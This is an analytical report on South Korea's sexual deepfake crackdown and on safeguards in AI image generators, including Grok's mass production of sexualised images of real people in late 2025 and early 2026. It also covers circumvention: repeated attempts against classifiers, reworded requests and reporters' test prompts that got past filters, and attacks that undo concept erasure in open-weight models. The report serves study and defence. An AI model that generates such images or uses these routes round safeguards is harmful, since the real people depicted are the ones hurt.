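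Other police figures make it plausible that bookings really fell, though perhaps not by half. Police had booked 506 people in 2024 by 25 October, and 설 puts the number before the crackdown at 267. Subtracting these from the later totals gives roughly 140 bookings a month from November 2024 to March 2025 and 105 a month from April to October 2025. If all the totals count the same offences, bookings were already declining before 2026, and police based their June 2026 claim on a comparison with the busiest winter on record.

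Police booked about 296 people a month for all online sexual violence in the year to October 2025, and about 251 a month in the six months from 17 November. Excluding deepfake suspects, the monthly number rose slightly, from about 176 to 191, so the fall was not simply a general slowdown in police work. Financial News also reported that police meant the new crackdown to focus on crimes that use deepfakes and generative AI. But 장 writes that police concentrated on sites with foreign servers and on distribution through foreign social media, where suspects are harder to trace. Detectives who spend months on one site operator will book fewer people than detectives who handle school cases.

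Police said at the August 2026 forum, two months after the announcement, that deepfake crime had increased sharply, according to Seoul Shinmun's *디지털 성착취, 사전대응 필요* (2026). They probably had not changed their minds, since the figures The Korea Times reported from the forum came from the crackdown that ended in October 2025 and could not show a fall in 2026.

The support centre's data are less up to date. According to 백 and 박, the centre helped 1,807 victims of deepfakes and other edited images in 2024, and 92 percent of them were in their twenties or younger. By 25 August, 781 people had contacted it about deepfakes, so the number seeking help each month seems to have risen from about 100 before the school panic to more than 240 afterwards.

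*Digital sex crimes against minors in Korea rise nearly 30-fold* (Jung, 2026) reports the centre's 2025 figures for all digital sex crimes combined. The centre helped 3,052 victims aged 19 or younger that year, the first time the number had passed 3,000. The total includes cases involving hidden-camera footage and real intimate images, so deepfake cases could have fallen while other cases rose. But the figures show no sign that young Koreans needed less help after the crackdown.

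### Reports fell before the ban took effect

Police had claimed success once before. In late October 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Police Arrest 506 Deepfake Sexual Crime Suspects and Detain 23 This Year* reported that active arrest efforts had slowed the crime. The evidence was a drop in reports per day.

| Period in 2024 | Reports to police per day |
|---|---|
| January–July | 1.4 |
| 1 January–27 August | 1.9 |
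| 28 August–25 September | 12.7 |
| 7–13 September | 17.6 |
| 26 September–14 October | 5.7 |
| 18–25 October | 2.9 |

The Asia Business Daily's *Deepfake Sexual Crimes Reported at an Average of 12.66 Cases per Day* gives the averages before and after the crackdown began, and The Korea Times' *Police apprehend 506 suspects over deepfake sex crimes this year* gives the two weekly rates. The figure for the weeks in between is the difference between two running totals. Police had received 812 reports by 25 September, according to The Korea Times' *387 apprehended for deepfake sex crimes this year, 80% teenagers* (2024), and 921 by 14 October, according to The Phnom Penh Post's *South Korean police nab 474 suspects over deepfake sex crimes*.

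The ban on possession and viewing took effect on 16 October. By then, daily reports had already completed about four-fifths of their fall from the September peak to the late October level. Offenders could have stopped earlier because they knew the law was coming, as the National Assembly had passed it on 26 September amid wide publicity. But the fall in reports is a poor measure of that, because victims often report fakes that are months or years old, as in the Seoul National University case. The timing of reports mostly reflects when people came forward. Once those who had learned of old fakes during the panic had reported them, the daily number would have fallen even if offenders had carried on as before.

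Some people who came forward may not have appeared in a deepfake. In Gyeonggi province, a response team received 133 reports between 26 August and 27 September 2024, but the province recorded helping only 95 deepfake victims in the whole year. The offices may count differently, but unverified lists of schools were circulating, so many girls had reason to ask for help before they knew whether an image of them existed.

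The low level of late October doesn't seem to have lasted either. Police recorded 1,827 deepfake-related crimes over the following twelve months, or five a day. That total includes crimes that police discovered themselves, such as possession, so it doesn't prove that victims began reporting more again. But even the lowest rate in October was twice the average for January to July.

### When police figures fell before

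Police ran an earlier crackdown on sexual deepfakes in 2021. According to The Asia Business Daily's *94 Arrested for Illegal Production and Distribution of 'Deepfake' Synthetic Content*, 65 of the 94 people they caught were teenagers. A police official thought young people had treated the crime as a joke or wrongly believed nobody would punish them. Police gave the forum a similar explanation in 2026.

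Recorded false video crimes and related threats fell by 35 percent afterwards, from 259 in 2021 to 170 in 2022 and 168 in 2023, according to 백 and 박. Over the same two years, the commission's deepfake items rose from 1,913 to 7,187.

The police figures were a poor measure of how common the offence was in those years. The offenders in both university cases were making and posting fakes then, and few victims went to the police.

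In 2026, Telegram answers most police requests, police identify suspects in a larger share of recorded cases, and schools have told pupils where to report. A fall in police figures should therefore be better evidence of a fall in offending than it was in 2022. But the 2022 episode is a good reason not to prefer the police figures over the commission's just because the police figures count crimes.

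The yearly crime statistics also don't form a consistent series. For 2024, 백 and 박 give 550 crimes and Edaily's *가짜라 피해 없다?* (2026) gives 565, although police had received 964 reports by 25 October. The total of 1,827 for the 2024–25 crackdown comes from a separate count, so the threefold rise from 550 may be largely due to different counting rules.

### How suspects can fall while items rise

A single offender can produce many images. The Seoul police officer in Jung's report counts as one suspect, but if he had posted all of his roughly 2,600 deepfakes on open websites, he could have added more to the commission's count than it recorded in an average month of 2025.

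School cases, by contrast, often add more to the number of suspects than to the commission's count of items. The eight boys in the Gyeonggi middle school case reported by Seoul Shinmun add eight suspects and perhaps no items, because pictures that pupils share among themselves may never reach a website. If there were fewer such cases and more people producing images in bulk, bookings would fall while items rose.

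The police and the commission also deal with different victims. A police case usually begins when a person finds a fake of herself, and police need a suspect they can reach. The commission deals with fakes on any site that Koreans can open, including fakes of K-pop singers that may have been made abroad, for which Korean police will seldom book anyone. The commission's published totals don't separate celebrities from other victims, so we can't tell how much of the rise comes from fakes of celebrities.

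Some of the increase may reflect more searching and more requests. Police roughly doubled their monthly removal requests after November 2025, and some of those must have concerned deepfakes. An image that appears on several sites can also need a separate request for each, which would raise the count without a new fake.

The commission's reorganisation also complicates the figures. 백 and 박 write that its predecessor ran a special subcommittee for digital sex crimes until September 2025, when the new body was about to take over. Any interruption in reviews could have pushed items from late 2025 into 2026. The Korea Herald describes the figures as items received for review, which a backlog shouldn't affect. But the figures for 2021 to 2024 almost exactly match the number of removal and blocking requests that 백 and 박 list for those years, so they may count finished decisions instead.

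Combining 2025 with the first eight months of 2026 removes the effect of any delay between them. The combined average is 1,659 items a month, which is lower than in 2024 but nearly three times the 2023 level. The reorganisation could therefore explain why 2026 looks so much worse than 2025, but not why both years are so far above 2023.

In 2026, police were probably catching fewer Koreans making fakes of people they knew than in the winter after the scandal. The amount of material on the open web does not appear to have shrunk and probably grew. It is less certain that fewer people were making fakes of acquaintances, because bookings would also fall if offenders left Telegram for apps that share less with police.

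### What could have caused a fall

If the offence did become less common after early 2025, the ban would be one of many possible causes, because much else changed in the same two years.

Several measures besides the ban could have discouraged offenders. Telegram began handing over account data in October 2024, the month the ban took effect. Police had started their crackdown that August and later renewed it twice, and in June 2025 they gained undercover powers for cases with adult victims. They had also been using deepfake detection software since 2024, according to Herald Corp's *딥페이크 성범죄물 반드시 잡힌다* (2026). School police officers gave lessons, and in early 2026 police released short videos aimed at teenagers.

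ABC News also reported that girls and women took their photographs off social media in August 2024. If they kept their accounts private afterwards, some offenders would have found it harder to get a picture. Any resulting fall in the offence would have come from potential victims restricting their own use of social media, so it would be odd to count it as a success for the law.

Fading publicity about deepfakes after the martial law declaration of December 2024 could have lowered the police figures even if offending did not change. Pupils who hear less about deepfakes are less likely to search for fakes of themselves or to report a classmate.

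Image generators meanwhile became cheaper and easier to use, and their output became more convincing, which should have increased the number of offences. Any decline would therefore mean that other factors together outweighed the effect of better tools, and even without a decline, the law may have prevented a bigger rise. Comparing one year's total with the next cannot reveal either effect.

The police have used the same law to explain opposite trends. In November 2025 they attributed a 47.8 percent rise in arrests for online sexual crime partly to the amendment, which had widened the range of punishable acts, and partly to AI tools that made deepfakes easier to produce, The Korea Herald reported. In June 2026 they credited the law with a fall in crime. Both explanations could be right, since a new offence can lead to more arrests at first and deter people later. But if a rise and a fall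 both count in the law's favour, the totals can't be used to test whether it works.

A proper test needs a comparison group, but the ban took effect across the whole country on the same day. Researchers could partly solve this by comparing cases by the victims' age. The child-protection law already punished possessing or viewing the fakes it covered, so the ban changed little for those cases. If the ban itself deterred people, crimes under Article 14-2 should have fallen further than deepfake crimes under the child-protection law. Police divided their 2024–25 total into 1,553 under Article 14-2 and 274 under the child-protection law, and the same split for 2026 would allow a first comparison.

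Even that comparison would mix the ban's effect with that of the June 2025 extension of undercover work, which also affected only cases with adult victims. And after the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on composites of minors, police and prosecutors may treat some fakes they would earlier have put under the child-protection law as ordinary false videos, which would also distort the comparison.

Repeating the Education Ministry's survey of late 2024 would help more. The ministry asked students whether they had seen a sexual deepfake, and their answers don't depend on whether anyone went to the police. Asking whether they had made one, with a credible promise of anonymity, would be better still.

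### The contrast with Japan

Japan had access to the same image generators but did not have Korea's ban. *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half* (2026) reports that Japanese police handled 123 cases of AI-generated sexual deepfakes of children from January to June 2026, compared with 60 a year earlier and 114 in all of 2025. In 83 of the 123 cases, the suspects attended the victim's school, which makes these offences much like the Korean school cases.

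If better tools alone determined the number of cases, Korean police figures should have risen too. The contrast is some evidence that something in Korea held the offence down, and the law and the crackdown are obvious candidates.

The support is weak, though. Japan's figures cover only children, while Korea's cover victims of all ages and show a fall in suspects rather than in cases. Korea was also coming down from its extreme 2024 peak. Japan may have been at an earlier point in the same sequence, with teachers and parents just starting to recognise and report such images. A modest change in reporting could account for a rise from 60 to 123 cases in a country of more than 120 million people.

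Korea's monthly police figures were also higher than Japan's, despite Korea's more favourable trend. Japanese police handled about 20 child cases a month, while Korean police, in a country with less than half the population, booked about 60 suspects a month even after the fall. Part of the gap arises because Korean law is broader and the Korean figures include adult victims. Even so, it would be hard to argue from these numbers that Korea has less of the problem than Japan.

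A better comparison would use several countries, count the same offence in each, and start well before 2024. Comparing South Korea only with Japan makes it too easy to pick a neighbour whose figures suit the argument.

### Certainty and severity

Research on other crimes offers some guidance on which parts of the Korean response could have worked. In the simplest version of the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model, a person considering a crime multiplies the size of the punishment by the chance of receiving it. Raising a sentence from five years to seven would then deter as much as raising the chance of punishment from 5 percent to 7 percent.

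In his 2013 review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, Daniel Nagin found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does, and he attributed most of the effect of certainty to the risk of being caught. Longer sentences add years far in the future, and many offenders don't know the maximum sentence. The economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found only a small drop in offending among young offenders in Florida when they turned 18, even though the penalties they faced rose sharply.

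That matters for Korea, where most suspects are teenagers. The higher maximum sentence for making a fake probably did little by itself, especially because courts often suspend sentences and many young suspects never reach a criminal court. Better identification of suspects is a more plausible deterrent. The police explanation of June 2026, that people have learned that punishment is certain, fits this research. But police offered no evidence that people believe this, and the belief would be mistaken.

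The clearance rate of 80 percent applies only to crimes that police have recorded. Suppose, for illustration, that one sexual deepfake in ten leads to a recorded crime. The maker's chance of being identified would then be 8 percent, compared with about 6 percent at the 2023 clearance rate, which was at most 62 percent. Getting more victims to discover and report fakes could raise the chance of identification much more than clearing the remaining fifth of recorded cases.

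The amendment makes punishment more certain as well as more severe. Prosecutors no longer have to prove an intent to distribute, and possession is now a crime, so they are more likely to convict a suspect whom police have already identified. Any deterrence may therefore be due to the law as well as the crackdown.

Undercover work could deter people who never meet an officer. In *Over 1,400 busted as police go undercover in war on deepfake porn*, Lee Keun-woo, a law professor at Gachon University, compares it to patrolling a high-crime area and argues that police should let offenders know they are watching. Research on street patrols gives some reason for optimism, as reviews by Anthony Braga and colleagues have found that concentrating police on a few high-crime places reduces crime there, usually without pushing it into nearby streets. These findings may not apply to Telegram, where a room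 can close and reopen the same day with stricter entry rules.

People who only view the images are probably so unlikely to be caught that fear of punishment deters few of them. The ban might still change their behaviour by making it clear that viewing is wrong, or by giving a pupil an excuse to refuse when a friend offers to show them an image. These effects would take years to develop and would hardly appear in police figures.

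Korean law has the least influence over people abroad who make and post fakes of Korean singers, because they face little risk from Korean police however certain or severe punishment becomes inside the country. If they account for much of the material on foreign sites, the commission's count could keep rising even while fewer Koreans commit the offence.

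## Safeguards in generators that run on a company's servers

A man abroad who makes sexual deepfakes of a Korean singer faces little risk from Korean police, but the provider of a hosted image generator can refuse his request wherever he lives. Because the image is generated on its servers, the provider can inspect the user's text, the photograph that often comes with it, and the resulting image before anyone sees it. With an open-weight model, whoever runs the copy decides which checks to keep.

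### Where a provider can check

Suppose a student uploads a classmate's Instagram photograph and asks for a version without clothes. His provider can use seven kinds of check.

| Check | What it examines | What it decides | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and age | Login, proof of age, payment details | Whether this person may use the image tool | Teenagers borrow an adult's account; adults who won't show ID lose access |
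| Text screening | The written request | Whether to pass it on | Misses abuse in harmless-sounding words; blocks innocent requests that mention nudity |
| Photograph screening | The uploaded picture | Whether it shows a real person or a minor | Misjudges ages near 18; can't always tell a real face from a generated one |
| Refusal by the model | The whole conversation | Whether to comply | Gives in to a misleading story; refuses harmless edits |
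| Check on the finished image | The new picture | Whether to show it | Passes humiliating images without nudity; withholds ordinary beach pictures |
| Rate limit | Number of requests over a period | Whether to accept another one yet | Users open more accounts; heavy users with honest purposes have to wait |
| Logs | Stored requests, images and account data | Whether to suspend or report someone afterwards | False details lead nowhere; the account holder may not be the person who typed |

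OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, describes a service with several of these layers. A language model first checks the request against the company's policies and refuses some requests outright. A second model then examines the text and any uploaded picture, and checks the finished image before the user sees it. Examining the text and picture together matters because shortening a dress is harmless in a shop's catalogue photo but abusive in a photograph of a teacher.

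Older filters are weaker against this kind of abuse. According to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, told investigators that it screened for words such as "child" and compared pictures with lists of known child abuse images. Comparing pictures with those lists would not flag a classmate's ordinary school photograph, because the lists don't include such photographs.

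None of these checks can establish whether the woman in the picture consented. The commissioner accepted that verifying consent may be impractical for a chatbot open to everyone, but did not accept this as an excuse. A provider can avoid the question by refusing to make sexual edits of any real person, though this also turns away adults who want such pictures of themselves.

Even careful human reviewers disagree about some images. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, had three people label the same 200 conversations with xAI's chatbot Grok. They usually agreed, but sometimes differed on whether an image was intimate, whether it showed a real person, or whether the edited image showed the same person as the original. A classifier trained on such judgments will reproduce these inconsistencies.

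### False alarms in a million requests

A hypothetical service receives a million image requests, 1,000 of them abusive. Its classifier detects 95 percent of the abusive requests and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones.

| | Abusive requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 9,990 |
| Passed | 50 | 989,010 |

Only 8.7 percent of the requests this classifier flags are abusive. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would raise that share to about half, but providers usually do this by making the classifier less sensitive, which lets more abuse through.

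The harm from wrongly flagging a request depends on what the provider does next. A user whose holiday picture is blocked can reword the request or give up, and loses little time. Suspending 9,990 innocent people or reporting them to the police would do serious harm. A provider can therefore refuse an edit on fairly weak evidence but should need much stronger evidence before it closes an account or contacts the police.

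The classifier's flags are also more likely to be right when abuse is common. If half of the million requests were abusive, the same classifier would catch 475,000 of them and wrongly flag 5,000 harmless requests, so about 99 percent of its flags would be right.

Fontana and colleagues found the same problem in real data. They used an openly available model to screen 50,041 conversations in which Grok had produced an image. The model flagged 2,643 of them, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526. The other 42 percent of the flags were wrong, although the model flagged only about 2 percent of the harmless conversations.

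Users can also try again after the classifier blocks them. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past it, someone who tried ten times would have about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but the possibility of repeated attempts is still the main reason to limit the number of requests and suspend people who keep making abusive ones.

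### What providers promise and what they have measured

The main providers already forbid sexual deepfakes. OpenAI says they violate its usage policies. xAI's policy banned "depicting likeness of persons in a pornographic manner" before the events of December 2025, so a written rule is weak evidence of what a tool will do.

Rules on ordinary pictures of real people vary more, even within one company. When OpenAI launched its video generator Sora 2, it restricted uploads that showed a photorealistic person. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reports that by March 2026 users could upload pictures of people after attesting that those people had consented. This requirement is unlikely to stop someone who is willing to make a fake of a classmate, but the attestation might later serve as evidence that the user knew consent was necessary.

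OpenAI has published results from testing its image service with prompts it wrote to produce forbidden images. The better of its two new models returned a harmless picture for 10.4 percent of the sexual prompts, and the system blocked 89.1 percent. The remaining 0.52 percent produced a forbidden image that the user would have seen, compared with 2.07 percent for the previous version.

Those percentages are consistent with one of 193 prompts getting through this time and four before. With so few, the true rate for such prompts could be close to 3 percent, and OpenAI notes that none of the differences in unsafe images shown was statistically significant. OpenAI also gives no separate figure within the sexual category for undressing a real person in an uploaded photograph. It counts "compromising depictions of real people" in a mixed category that also includes religious satire, and 1.64 percent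 of prompts in that category got through.

The results suggest that a provider can stop the great majority of straightforward attempts, but they can't show how well the service blocks people who spend hours inventing their own approaches.

### Grok, December 2025 and January 2026

The nearest thing to an experiment with safeguards took place on X, a social media platform in the same corporate group as xAI, Grok's developer. Anyone on X could tag @Grok in a reply to someone else's post and ask it to change the picture. The result appeared publicly in the same thread, often where the woman in the photograph would see it. People could also use Grok privately, inside X or through a separate website and app.

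xAI had added these abilities over many months. @Grok could generate images from March 2025 and edit them about a month later. A new model in July was better at preserving the face in the original photograph. In August xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" for adult content on its website, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by a European research group. Then, on 23 and 24 December, an "Edit Image" button appeared on pictures across X, including other people's.

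On 28 December xAI began investigating sexual images made without consent, and @Grok posted an apology for a sexual image of two young girls. Three days later Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. The New York Times reported that interest then surged, with @Grok posting more than 4.4 million images in the nine days from 31 December, 14 times as many as in the previous nine days (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*).

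Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexual. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women among 525,000 images and another to judge whether those pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, classified 12,995 of a random sample of 20,000 images as sexualised. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* repeats that figure. Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher, analysed what the account posted in 24 hours (Fortune, 2026).

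| Estimate | Period | Sexual share | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December–1 January | 53% (people in minimal attire) | No total |
| Conger and colleagues | 31 December–8 January | At least 41% (women only) | 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December–8 January | 65% (women, men and children) | 3 million |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours | 85% | 6,700 an hour |

The nonprofit's total includes an estimated 23,000 images of children, which it extrapolated from 101 in the sample. Its broad definition counted anyone in underwear or swimwear. None of the four estimates establishes that every picture showed a real person who had not agreed, so the number of sexual deepfakes must be lower than the totals.

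@Grok's rate was still far above the average of 79 new undressing images an hour that Oh found on the five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes. At the rate she found for @Grok, it would take three and a half hours to post as many sexual images as there were sexual deepfakes handled by Korea's media standards commission in all of 2024.

X and xAI blamed "adversarial users" for getting round the safeguards with innocuous-sounding words, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests worked. The scale of the misuse fits AI Forensics' explanation better, though some users no doubt made both kinds of request.

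### What changed after the restrictions

On 8 January, eleven days after the company began investigating, only paying subscribers could still generate images through @Grok. xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it blocked the account from producing sexual deepfakes of identifiable people that same day and extended the block to the private versions on 14 January.

X announced its own restrictions in the middle of the month. It would no longer let anyone, paying or not, use the @Grok account to edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing such as bikinis. It would also block users from generating such pictures on X in countries where they are illegal, according to a statement DW quoted.

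AI Forensics found that the share of publicly posted images showing people in minimal attire had already fallen from about half to under 10 percent by 13–14 January. The payment rule alone could explain why there were fewer images, but it doesn't obviously explain why the remaining ones were so much less sexual. The new filters probably caused a good part of that change.

The payment rule is relevant to Korea because most suspects there are teenagers. Paying for a subscription is inconvenient for a 15-year-old and usually leaves a record of who paid. AI Forensics objected that X had "monetized the restriction rather than removing the capability", and an adult with a card could still make sexual deepfakes wherever the filters failed.

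These safeguards failed in places. Conger and colleagues found that @Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but would put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also reported that Grok's website and app still produced sexual content in private, and AI Forensics found the same on 20 January. These findings are hard to reconcile with xAI's statement that its block had covered both since 14 January.

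Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026) describes a more direct test, in which nine reporters gave Grok prompts written as realistic cases of abuse. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts, and five days later for 29 of 43, according to Malwarebytes. In 31 of the 45 cases from the first round, the reporters had said that the person was vulnerable or would be humiliated by the picture. Systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused the same prompts.

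This is the best evidence that Grok's failure resulted mostly from choice or neglect. The reporters had put the warning in the request, so no classifier was needed to infer it. Three competitors refused, and xAI could presumably have made Grok do the same.

Fontana and colleagues measured what remained on the public account between 19 February and 27 March. Grok had fulfilled a request for an intimate image in about 3 percent of the conversations in which it generated an image. In 57 of these 1,526 cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture. Excluding them lowers the share to 2.94 percent.

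That 3 percent isn't directly comparable with the 53 or 65 percent of early January, because the studies counted different things. Fontana and colleagues required an explicit request as well as a matching result, and they have no figures from before the restrictions. But their study shows that the abuse continued on every day of the period, after two rounds of measures meant to stop it.

Two of their other findings could help providers. Nine users accounted for a fifth of the cases, and people with more than one case accounted for 56 percent, so suspending a few accounts quickly might prevent many cases. Most requests asked for changes to clothing, pose or exposure that can look harmless one at a time, such as opening a shirt or making a dress transparent. A filter that checks only for nudity or crude words would miss many of them. At least some of the people pictured were not public figures.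 The model classified 23 percent as private individuals, though it assigned these roles correctly only about half the time.

X gave a vaguer measurement of its own in March, when it told the Canadian commissioner that its "unwanted sexual content violations" had fallen by about half. The commissioner replied that it was unclear what total had halved, and that xAI had given no figures for its separate app and website. In June the commissioner found that the companies had not shown that their safeguards worked. The companies refused a recommendation to suspend the image tool until they could show this, but agreed to annual outside audits.

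Grok was still hosting sexual deepfakes of famous women that month, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In November, the US states of Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, now xAI's parent company, over Grok's safeguards, according to 송's *버지니아·오리건, 스페이스X 상대 첫 소송…그록 ‘스파이시 모드’ 안전장치 회피 주장* (2026). New Mexico followed on 1 December with a complaint about sexual images of real children and adults living in the state, according to 송's *뉴멕시코주, 83쪽 소장으로 머스크·xAI 제소…그록 성적 이미지 책임 묻는다* (2026).

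The episode is a flawed experiment because the payment rule and the first filters took effect together, while regulators were opening investigations. The trend Musk had helped start may also have been fading anyway. Nobody measured how many users moved to Grok's private versions or to another company's tool.

It is strong evidence that a carelessly released generator can produce far more sexual images than any group of Telegram rooms has, and that the same company can cut the number posted publicly within days. It is weaker evidence that safeguards reduce abuse below its usual level, because much of the abuse that the restrictions stopped had begun only a few weeks earlier. The measurements also cover mainly public posts. A Korean student who wants a fake of a classmate for a closed chat room would have more reason to use the private app, where outsiders can count very few of the images.

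### What Korean regulators did

On 14 January 2026 the Korea Media and Communications Commission, a regulator separate from the media standards commission, told X to prevent illegal activity through Grok and to submit a plan for limiting minors' access to harmful content. The Korea Times' *Korea moves to investigate Grok over sexually exploitative deepfake images* (2026) reports that X had two weeks to reply. The commission also asked for documents on Grok's safety measures and reminded X that making and distributing sexual images without consent is a crime in Korea.

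If X ignored the request, the commission could impose an administrative fine of at most 10 million won ($6,870). A person who looks at one sexual deepfake faces a fine of up to 30 million won, or prison. Although X's fine would have been for failing to answer rather than for what its tool produced, the comparison gives a fair idea of how much less pressure Korean regulators could put on the company than on its users.

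The Personal Information Protection Commission, the privacy regulator, meanwhile began a preliminary review to decide whether to investigate formally. It could argue that creating a sexual image of an identifiable person without consent may be unlawful handling of personal data. A similar argument succeeded in Canada. No result of either inquiry seems to be public.

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted more forcefully and moved to block Grok. Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks after X announced its restrictions, according to the Reuters report carried by LexisNexis. X changed the tool for users everywhere, so Korea again benefited from pressure that mostly came from abroad.

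### Tracing an image afterwards

Providers can also mark the images they do release. OpenAI attaches C2PA metadata to each file, a standard record of which tool made the picture. A screenshot doesn't keep that record, so OpenAI also uses SynthID, a Google DeepMind technique that hides a watermark in the picture itself. Many Sora videos also carried a visible moving watermark with the creator's name.

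A label that says "made with AI" can help a victim whose employer or family believes a fake is real, but it does little to reduce the harm in most of the Korean cases. Members of an "acquaintance humiliation room" know that the pictures are fake, since some of them supplied the photographs, and the pictures humiliate the victim anyway. AI Forensics also writes that fake images cause real harm.

Marks are more useful to investigators. Police can use a watermark to identify which company's tool made an image, and the company may then be able to find the account used to make it. OpenAI had internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora. A Korean detective would still need a foreign company to answer. A missing mark proves nothing, because many tools never add one.

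xAI's records show how far this can go. In July 2026 the company sued a Grok user, a man in his sixties from South Carolina, according to Financial News' *Why xAI Took Legal Action Against a Grok User* (2026). It accused him of uploading ordinary photographs of adults and children to make sexual deepfakes, and police had already arrested him in February. InternetUA's *xAI вперше подала до суду на користувача Grok* (2026) adds that xAI said it had suspended 52,222 accounts in 2026 and sent 73,604 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation, and that these had helped lead to at least 244 arrests.

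That is about one arrest for every 300 reports, though some investigations must still be under way. The clearinghouse handles material involving children, so a deepfake of an adult colleague would not normally reach police through it. Unless the provider chose to report the image, someone would first have to find it and ask the provider about it.

A visible "AI-generated" label across a clip could also help Korean prosecutors prove that a viewer knew what he was watching. The largest gap in the Korean record is that case reports rarely name the tool used. Police could start to fill that gap by recording the marks they find in files on seized phones.

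## Open-weight models and purpose-built nudification tools

xAI could cut the number of sexual images on X within days because every request to Grok passed through its own servers. Stability AI has no such control over Stable Diffusion, its family of open-weight image generators. People have been downloading these models since 2022 and can run them at home, where the company sees neither the requests nor the pictures.

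The developer of an open-weight model can include a filter for finished images, but it is a separate program that whoever runs the model can leave out. Age checks, rate limits and logs depend on a server, so a downloaded copy doesn't have them. Only safeguards built into the model's weights, or parameters, stay with the file, and the person who downloads it can change the weights too.

Most people who make sexual deepfakes with open-weight models probably pay a website or Telegram bot whose operator runs the model for them, rather than downloading it themselves. Like any hosted provider, the operator can see every request, but it makes money by accepting requests that other providers refuse.

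### Leaving images out of the training data

A developer can remove sexual images from the training data so that the model learns less about naked bodies. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on filtered data, according to *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024). DeepNude, an early undressing app, shows how much the data matter. It could not produce images of men because its maker had trained it only on images of women, as Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian recount in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026).

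Filters miss many sexual images in very large collections. If a collection contained 50 million sexual images and a filter caught 99 percent of them, 500,000 would remain. A stricter filter would also remove paintings, medical pictures and beach photographs.

A model can combine concepts it learned separately, so one trained on ordinary photographs of children and sexual images of adults may be able to produce sexual images of children without having been trained on any. Deleting known abuse material from the training data is therefore not enough. The developer would also have to remove either the sexual images or the images of children, and a model trained without images of children couldn't depict them for legitimate uses such as picture books. Ding and colleagues cite work showing that models can still generate sexual images of children even after filtering.

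In the Korean school cases, removing sexual images from the training data would matter more, because the user supplies the face. But filtering has to happen before training, and retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove an ability from a model that is already trained.

### Training a model to avoid nudity

Gandikota and colleagues introduced an influential method for removing concepts in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023). *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) explains that a diffusion model learns by predicting the random noise its developers have added to pictures. To make a new picture, the model starts with noise and removes a little at each step, while the user's prompt steers the result.

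Write ε(x, c, t) for the noise that the original model predicts in picture x at step t when the prompt is c, and ε(x, t) for its prediction without a prompt. The difference between the two is the effect of the prompt. If c is "nudity", that effect moves the picture towards a naked body. The researchers trained a copy of the model, ε′, to move the picture the other way:

ε′(x, c, t) → ε(x, t) − η [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

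The number η sets how strongly the copy moves away from the concept. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 for one point in the picture without a prompt and 0.5 with "nudity". The prompt adds 0.3, so with η = 1 the copy learns to predict 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1. Training repeats this for many noisy pictures and steps, reducing the squared difference between the copy's predictions and these targets. *Receler* (2023), which uses the same kind of target, describes the result as a lower probability that the image shows the concept.

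The method needs no nude pictures, because the original model generates the training targets from the word alone. For nudity, the researchers changed the parts of the model that don't read the prompt, since a model can generate nudity even when the prompt doesn't mention it. They reported that the method worked about as well as censoring the training data.

A simpler version trains the model to treat the unwanted word like a neutral prompt such as "a photo". According to *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation* (2024), removing "nudity" this way also lowers the quality of pictures of related concepts, such as a "woman" or a "person". If the edited model draws women badly, people can keep using an older one.

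Newer studies therefore test for damage to the model as well as removal of the concept. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) counts how many of 100 images generated for each removed concept still show it, and compares pictures from the original and altered models for 5,000 ordinary captions. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026) compares a new method with the 2023 one and seven others. Its tests include direct requests, paraphrases, neighbouring concepts and three kinds of deliberate attack. It also uses the harmless prompt "A photo of a person" to check for damage after removing nudity.

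Removal is often incomplete. Pham and colleagues, in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), found that none of the methods they examined had fully removed its target. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025), offer an explanation. One kind of removal makes the model less likely to produce the concept at all. Another only interferes with the way a prompt guides the model, so someone may still be able to produce the concept by another route. They also found a tension between avoiding side effects and resisting attacks. Two of them, Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, had helped devise the 2023 removal method.

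A model altered to remove "nudity" may still produce it when prompted with related words. *AEGIS* (2026) measures how far the removal also changes the model's predictions for synonyms of "nudity". *M-ErasureBench* (2025) tests whether altered models can reproduce a removed concept when given an existing image instead of a written request, which is closer to how someone undresses a classmate's photograph. The models were most vulnerable when the tester had access to the weights, as everyone who downloads an open-weight model does. The ten concepts in its image examples were things like dogs and ships, so this is only indirect evidence about nudity.

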